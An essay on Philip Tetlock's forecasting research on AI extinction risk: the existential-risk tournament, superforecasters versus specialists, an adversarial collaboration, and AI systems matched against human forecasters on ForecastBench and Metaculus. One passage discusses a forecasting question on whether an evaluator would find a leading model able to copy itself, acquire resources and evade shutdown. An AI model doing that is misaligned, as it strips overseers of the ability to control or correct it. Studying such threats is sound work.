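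In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a journal article on the tournament co-written with Tetlock, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views over the four months. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had already blamed delayed feedback for the bold long-range forecasts of experts devoted to one big theory.

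### What the near-term questions showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
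|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four questions are closely related and concern the same technology, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

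Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Neither beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

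Superforecasters have not been more accurate than specialists overall so far, and on AI they have been less accurate. The evidence is slightly better for the bet about false alarms. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. Specialists seem to have expected faster technological change in both fields, which made them less accurate on green technology but more accurate on AI.

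Later evidence about AI points the same way. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored several groups' forecasts, and his own, against the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he concluded that even he had expected too little progress.

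The illustrative tree in the 2022 paper included a 50% chance that AI would score above 70% on the APPS programming problems by 2030. Developers have moved to harder coding tests and rarely report APPS scores for their leading models, so the forecast is hard to resolve. Still, 50% now looks too low, because forecasters badly underestimated progress on the other benchmarks. Tying a long-range forecast to one test is risky because people may stop using the test before the deadline.

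The tournament data give little support for the conclusion that the specialists are probably right about extinction as well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk, from AI or anything else.

A survey after the tournament suggests why faster AI progress would not settle the argument. Superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction to 1%. The specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI arrives, then, the superforecasters' estimate was about a sixth of the specialists'. The comparison is rough because the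 later question covered extinction from any cause.

### Ignorance or selection

One explanation for the gap is that superforecasters know too little about AI and rely on habits that fail when the world changes abruptly. Tetlock himself doubted in 2019 that anyone is a superforecaster when it comes to historical discontinuities. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where expecting things to stay roughly the same is usually accurate. Their AI forecasts are what one would expect if they applied that habit to a field where it works poorly.

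Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), lends this some support. Field found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* similarly guessed that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters whose estimates of AI risk were much higher, had deeper technical knowledge than the XPT's superforecasters. However, the two groups had answered different questions.

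The opposite explanation is that the specialists were worried before they became specialists. Few people spend a career on AI catastrophe if they think it has a 1 in 300 chance of happening. The XPT's recruitment may have strengthened this selection effect. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and according to the tournament's 2023 report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

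In the 2025 article, Karger and colleagues add that people strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues regard this as a sign of motivated thinking on questions where forecasters will get no feedback. The overestimates suggest that these participants misjudged opinion outside their own circle. The long-range forecasts seem weaker evidence of motivated thinking, because someone who honestly believes the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet would also forecast low risk by 2030 and high risk by 2100.

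Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle the matter either. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top 20% of AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below their groups' medians. If skill at this task indicates accuracy, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored specialists because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

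I find neither explanation sufficient alone.

### Looking for events that would change minds

FRI next tried to find out which events before 2030 would bring the two sides closer to agreement. In a 2024 case study of conditional trees, Tegan McCaslin, Tetlock and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions with 2030 deadlines were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

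The result supports the idea that interviewing specialists produces better questions. It doesn't directly test the 2022 bet, since nobody compared trees built by specialists with trees built by superforecasters. "Informative" here means that eight people expected to change their minds, but they may not when the time comes.

The other project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it with 22 people in April and May 2023, and Tetlock co-wrote the report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

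Critics of the XPT complained that participants did not engage properly with one another's arguments. Karger thinks the new project largely answers this complaint. He told Rodriguez that people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and understood the other side well by the end, but their views converged very little. He was sadder that a second hypothesis failed, which was that the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Learning the answer to the best question they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap by 2030.

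That question was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening. Since their present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities, a negative finding would lower it only to about 0.09%. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The concerned group would also change its estimate a lot depending on whether major powers fought a declared war lasting at least a year by 2030. Karger suggests that they expected such a war to speed up investment in AI.

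The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned saw a 40% chance. Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about timing. That seems partly right, but the 1,000-year question covered more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population with a large fall in wellbeing, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the broader definition.

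Karger concluded that the sides differ in their long-run expectations and in their general view of the world, such as whether institutions respond well to new dangers. XPT participants who gave higher estimates for one risk had also tended to give higher estimates for others, as one would expect if some people think the world is more fragile. If Karger is right, better evidence about AI systems will change people's minds slowly.

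In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) enlarged its sample of specialists by launching the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 people from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy for new forecasts about once a month. Because the same people forecast repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind when AI progress surprises them. A single tournament could not show this for events after it closed.

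### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these estimates. A forecaster normally starts from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. For a coin toss, earlier tosses are a highly reliable guide. For car accidents, estimates might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's point that an event that looks unique may also belong to a broader class. They think the analyst chooses the class by intuition, and that extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class.

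Tetlock's reply to Safire, that forecasters had been well calibrated on supposedly unique events, doesn't answer this objection. Those forecasters could draw on past referendums and debt crises, and researchers could check hundreds of their answers. Karger, who concedes much of the point, told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's numbers might be too high or too low.

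Tetlock defends publishing explicit estimates of AI risk because they let people see where they disagree and track how opinion changes, much as central banks have surveyed expectations of inflation for decades. The analogy is imperfect because inflation forecasts can soon be checked against the actual rate. But legislators who hold hearings on AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter, though they rarely say how large. As Tetlock argued against Taleb, policy still depends on a judgment of probability when no one states it.

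How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. These studies can't settle whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%. Some cost-benefit analyses depend on that difference, but a decision about where to spend a little more money may not. When the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. They agreed less about total spending. When asked after the tournament to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

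## AI systems as forecasters

All the forecasts in Tetlock's studies of AI risk came from people. Over the past decade, he has gone from expecting machines to help human forecasters to thinking that machines may soon surpass the best of them. His co-author Dan Gardner recalls in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) that they ended *Superforecasting* (2015) by predicting that people and machines together would produce the best forecasts.

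In 2019 Tetlock thought that how well AI systems could forecast depended on the subject. In his view, machine learning was making progress where data were plentiful, as with loan applications, but struggled with questions such as the course of the Syrian civil war. He therefore thought geopolitical analysts "might have a longer future" than loan officers. He also said superforecasters were already human-machine hybrids, because they use statistical tools.

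At the time, Tetlock was working on a contest in which people watched AI-controlled civilizations play the strategy game *Civilization V*, then forecast how the game would have gone if something had been different. He told 80,000 Hours that the rules barred machine learning because a program could play the game millions of times and learn the answers. Intelligence analysts can't rerun history, and the organisers wanted contestants to face the same limitation.

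The 2022 proposal by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock left open which mix of humans and AI would forecast existential risk best. By June 2026, Tetlock expected more from AI. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that he told a conference panel there that AI may soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans", and that this made it strange to spend so much time improving human judgment. He was talking about forecasting in general, and most of the evidence concerns questions whose answers can be checked within months.

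### Experiments with language models

In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, entered a forecasting tournament and did not do significantly better than someone answering 50% to every question. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite et al., 2024), which Tetlock co-wrote, tested whether a crowd of models would do better than a single model, as crowds of people usually do better than individuals. Twelve models answered 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on subjects from war in the Middle East to Indian air quality. Each model answered each question three times within 48 hours of its opening. The researchers compared the models' median forecast with that of the human crowd, which drew on 925 forecasters.

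The models' median forecast was clearly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the human median's. With only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a small difference, though an exploratory test ruled out medium-sized ones. The models also leaned toward "yes", with an average forecast significantly above 50% even though the outcomes split almost evenly.

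In a second study, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. This made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better, so the models were not making the best use of the human median.

A prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, is harder to match. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that crowds of models were much less accurate than one. Traders choose questions they know something about, react to one another's bets and bet again when news arrives, whereas each model answered alone.

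Tetlock's other 2024 experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), let 991 online participants consult a language model while they answered six forecasting questions. One group's assistant had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

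Both groups with the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The researchers had expected the good assistant to beat the deliberately biased one, but it did so only after they removed one question with unusual results. The gains were then 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. Because removing one of six questions changed the results that much, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The biased assistant may have helped because people could use its facts and arguments while discounting its numbers. But the control group's model was weaker and also gave no probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good advice from that of a better model.

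The researchers had also predicted that weaker forecasters would gain the most, and that the assistants would make the crowd less accurate by pushing everyone toward the same answer. The data did not consistently support either prediction.

Tetlock and his colleagues then studied how much the wording of prompts affects language models' forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) concludes that better prompts are unlikely to improve forecasts much. If so, telling the models in the silicon-crowd study to act as superforecasters probably made little difference.

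### How ForecastBench works

A model may do well on an ordinary test because the answers were in its training data. FRI's ForecastBench avoids this by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. Karger, Bastani and colleagues, including Tetlock, introduced the benchmark in a paper. Karger leads the project, and Tetlock now advises it.

Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Forecasters give probabilities, and the system scores them as the answers become known.

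ForecastBench's main score, the Brier Index, runs from 0 to 100. It is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and today's models answer different ones. For market questions, it compares each forecast's error with the error of the market price on the day the forecast was due.

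In the original paper, expert forecasters significantly outperformed the best model (*p* < 0.001). Early in 2026 superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress for the models, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before answering.

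By September the best specialised AI systems had almost caught up with superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives an index of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. These scores also show how limited even the best forecasters are. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

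### Is the parity real?

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's research and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) points out that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which the company says consistently outperform individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but FRI itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

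The other complaint is that models can copy market prices, because ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), an independent analyst, calculated in August that submitting those prices unchanged would score about 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. FRI's baseline models scored 51.5 without the prices, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with them.

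So copying market prices probably explains much of ordinary models' scores on these questions, but not the top result. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6. Both leads over the market could be luck, given the number of entries tested, and the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 questions with known answers.

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems each season. The table is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

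| Season | Score of the AI team against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Four professionals still beat every individual AI system, and the AI team included only the ten best systems. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so adding weaker models made the team much worse. But the professionals as a group no longer have a clear lead, even on fresh questions. Tetlock's forecast in June has held up well, and his 2019 division between loan officers and geopolitical analysts looks out of date for short-range questions.

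### From short-range accuracy to existential risk

Language models learn largely from human writing, so they may make the same mistakes as people. If they do, good scores on such questions could give people too much confidence in AI forecasts of extinction. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI systems, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections. He thinks these faults are probably fixable and that the systems' speed makes up for a good deal. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base more of a forecast on evidence where a person would have to guess.

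Averaging the forecasts of many models doesn't remove errors that the models share. Suppose every model's estimate is off by the same amount *b*, plus an independent error with variance *s*². The average of *n* models then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Adding models shrinks only the second term. The lean toward "yes" in the 2024 experiment was a shared error, but researchers could detect it because they soon learned the answers.

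The most worrying error that human and AI forecasters share is underestimating progress in AI, the technology that many specialists consider the greatest danger. Todd found that superforecasters have badly underestimated this progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at FRI, reports that AI forecasters underestimate it too. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. AI had solved one by November. Some experts doubt that there is a general problem.

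If AI systems agreed with superforecasters about the probability of extinction, that would prove little. An AI system that searches the web can find the XPT's published medians and repeat them, much as GPT-4.5 repeated market prices. Those prices were fairly accurate, but nobody knows whether the medians are accurate.

AI systems' forecasting skill may also not carry over to other kinds of question. Alexander writes that about a year before his post, FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The weaker results on conditional forecasts matter for Tetlock's program because conditional trees consist entirely of conditional questions.

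ForecastBench also doesn't test very small probabilities well. About half its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so it includes many unlikely events, but Brier-based scores barely distinguish one tiny probability from another. Gardner sees no reason to think AI forecasts alone can save anyone from rare, high-impact events, since there are too few such events to show whether a forecaster has any skill. He adds that public forecasts can change what happens. If a warning of catastrophe led governments to prevent it, the warning would be scored as a false alarm.

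Simulated worlds could partly make up for the shortage of cases. In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed using them to give people practice with probabilities below 1%. FRI is now testing whether AI can forecast the effects of changing one thing in a saved game of *Freeciv*, a free game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers could use the same method for rare disasters. A disaster that occurs in 1 game in 1,000 would happen about 100 times in 100,000 replays, enough to show which forecasters had judged its probability well.

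It is difficult to generalize from the game to the real world, a problem Tetlock called "the really big question" in 2019. He had found that some people who knew a lot about *Civilization V* forecast it poorly, while others who knew little but understood simple statistical rules did reasonably well. If knowing a game well doesn't reliably help people forecast it, a good record in *Freeciv* would be modest evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction.

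### Choosing the questions

Karger replied to Tetlock at the Harvard panel that human forecasting should become more useful. He said researchers often start from the academic literature, when they should start with questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help. He had given part of the reason in 2024, when he told Rodriguez that officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and easier to use an analyst's account of what is driving events.

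Gardner also thinks good questions will become more valuable as answers become easier to get. On September 1, 2001, any sensible forecast would have put a low probability on a major terrorist attack in the United States within six months, which would have been of little use to officials. Asking the question would have been more useful, because few people were thinking about terrorism. He admits that he and Tetlock only briefly mentioned in *Superforecasting* that asking and answering questions are different skills.

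This seems the right priority for existential risk, where a precise answer to a poorly chosen question is of little use. But AI systems may soon take over question writing from human forecasters. Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed the existence of data that nobody collects, but better models could overcome these faults, as they have overcome others.

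People may have reasons to keep forecasting even then. Harford notes that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. An official who only reads a machine's forecast does not get that benefit.
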